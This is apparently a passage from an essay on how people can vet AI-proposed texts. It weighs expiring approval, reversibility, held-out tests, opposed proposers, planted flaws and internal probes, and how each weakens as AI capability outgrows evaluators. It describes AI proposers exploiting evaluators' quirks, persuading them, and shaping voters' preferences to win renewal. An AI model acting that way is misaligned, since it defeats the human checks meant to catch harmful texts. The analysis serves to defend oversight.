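P(unsound | passed) × harm per year / r

If an unsound text has a 5 percent chance of being caught each year, it lasts 20 years on average. At 30 percent, it lasts a little over three. Doubling the yearly chance halves the expected harm. In the earlier case of refined persuasion, a proposal still had a 44 percent chance of being unsound after four passes, and halving that chance by testing alone would take about 18 more independent passes.

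This arithmetic depends on flaws becoming visible before the term ends. They may not if the term is too short. The easygoing sister, for example, might take several years to learn that getting upset works to her advantage. Some flaws also make renewal more likely. After a year under the guided-reflection clause, people may want what their guides encouraged them to want, and may vote for the clause in larger numbers. Organizers could hold a separate vote among people who have not lived under the clause.

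A company also has to be able to reverse a change. It would need to keep the previous text, and preferably a model trained on it, because changing a document does not change models that have already learned from it. It would also need to be willing to reverse the change even when doing so was expensive. Redwood Research suggests that a company might commit in advance, perhaps even through a legally binding contract, to act on evidence that would otherwise be too weak to prompt a strong response. For instance, a company could promise to restore the old text if arguments in trial households rose by an agreed amount.

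Frequent votes would make AI products less predictable and take up evaluators' time. Each renewal also adds a result that a later proposer could learn from.

### What still helps as the gap grows?

| Change | What it depends on | Main cost | As the gap grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationed held-out tests | The proposer exploits a panel's quirks, not tastes that everyone shares | New evaluators each round | Helps less |
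| Limits on the pitch | Persuasion comes from volume | Sound but complicated drafts suffer | Helps less |
| Limited search | A trustworthy source of drafts | Lower quality | Still helps, but gives up more |
| Opposed proposers | Different blind spots | More drafts to judge | Helps with flaws people can recognize |
| Planted flaws | Real flaws resemble planted ones | Effort and secrecy | Covers fewer of the real flaws |
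| Internal evidence | Detectable differences inside the model | Access, and doubtful power to convince | Uncertain |
| Expiring approval | Visible, reversible harm | Instability | Helps unless the text changes the voters or prevents reversal |

Rationing and limits on the pitch weaken first because a proposer can make up for them by understanding people better. They still take little effort and would stop cruder methods. Setting proposers against each other works for longer because the rivals can become more capable too, but only while evaluators can follow a criticism once a rival has made it.

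Limited search and expiring approval depend least on evaluators keeping up with the AI. A random choice from a trustworthy set of drafts is safe even if nobody can tell which drafts are bad, and people can notice that a clause has made their lives worse even if they didn't foresee it. Both changes have to be in place early, because organizers can't easily find a trustworthy source of drafts once every available model has trained on people's approval, or insist on an expiry date once they have approved a text without one.

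Using internal evidence is the only change that might reveal a flaw nobody has thought of before it harms anyone. On present results, organizers could reasonably let a probe send a draft back to the critics, but it would be unwise to let one approve a draft. Planted flaws can at least show when a test has stopped working on known kinds of flaw, so organizers should repeat that measurement with every new proposer.
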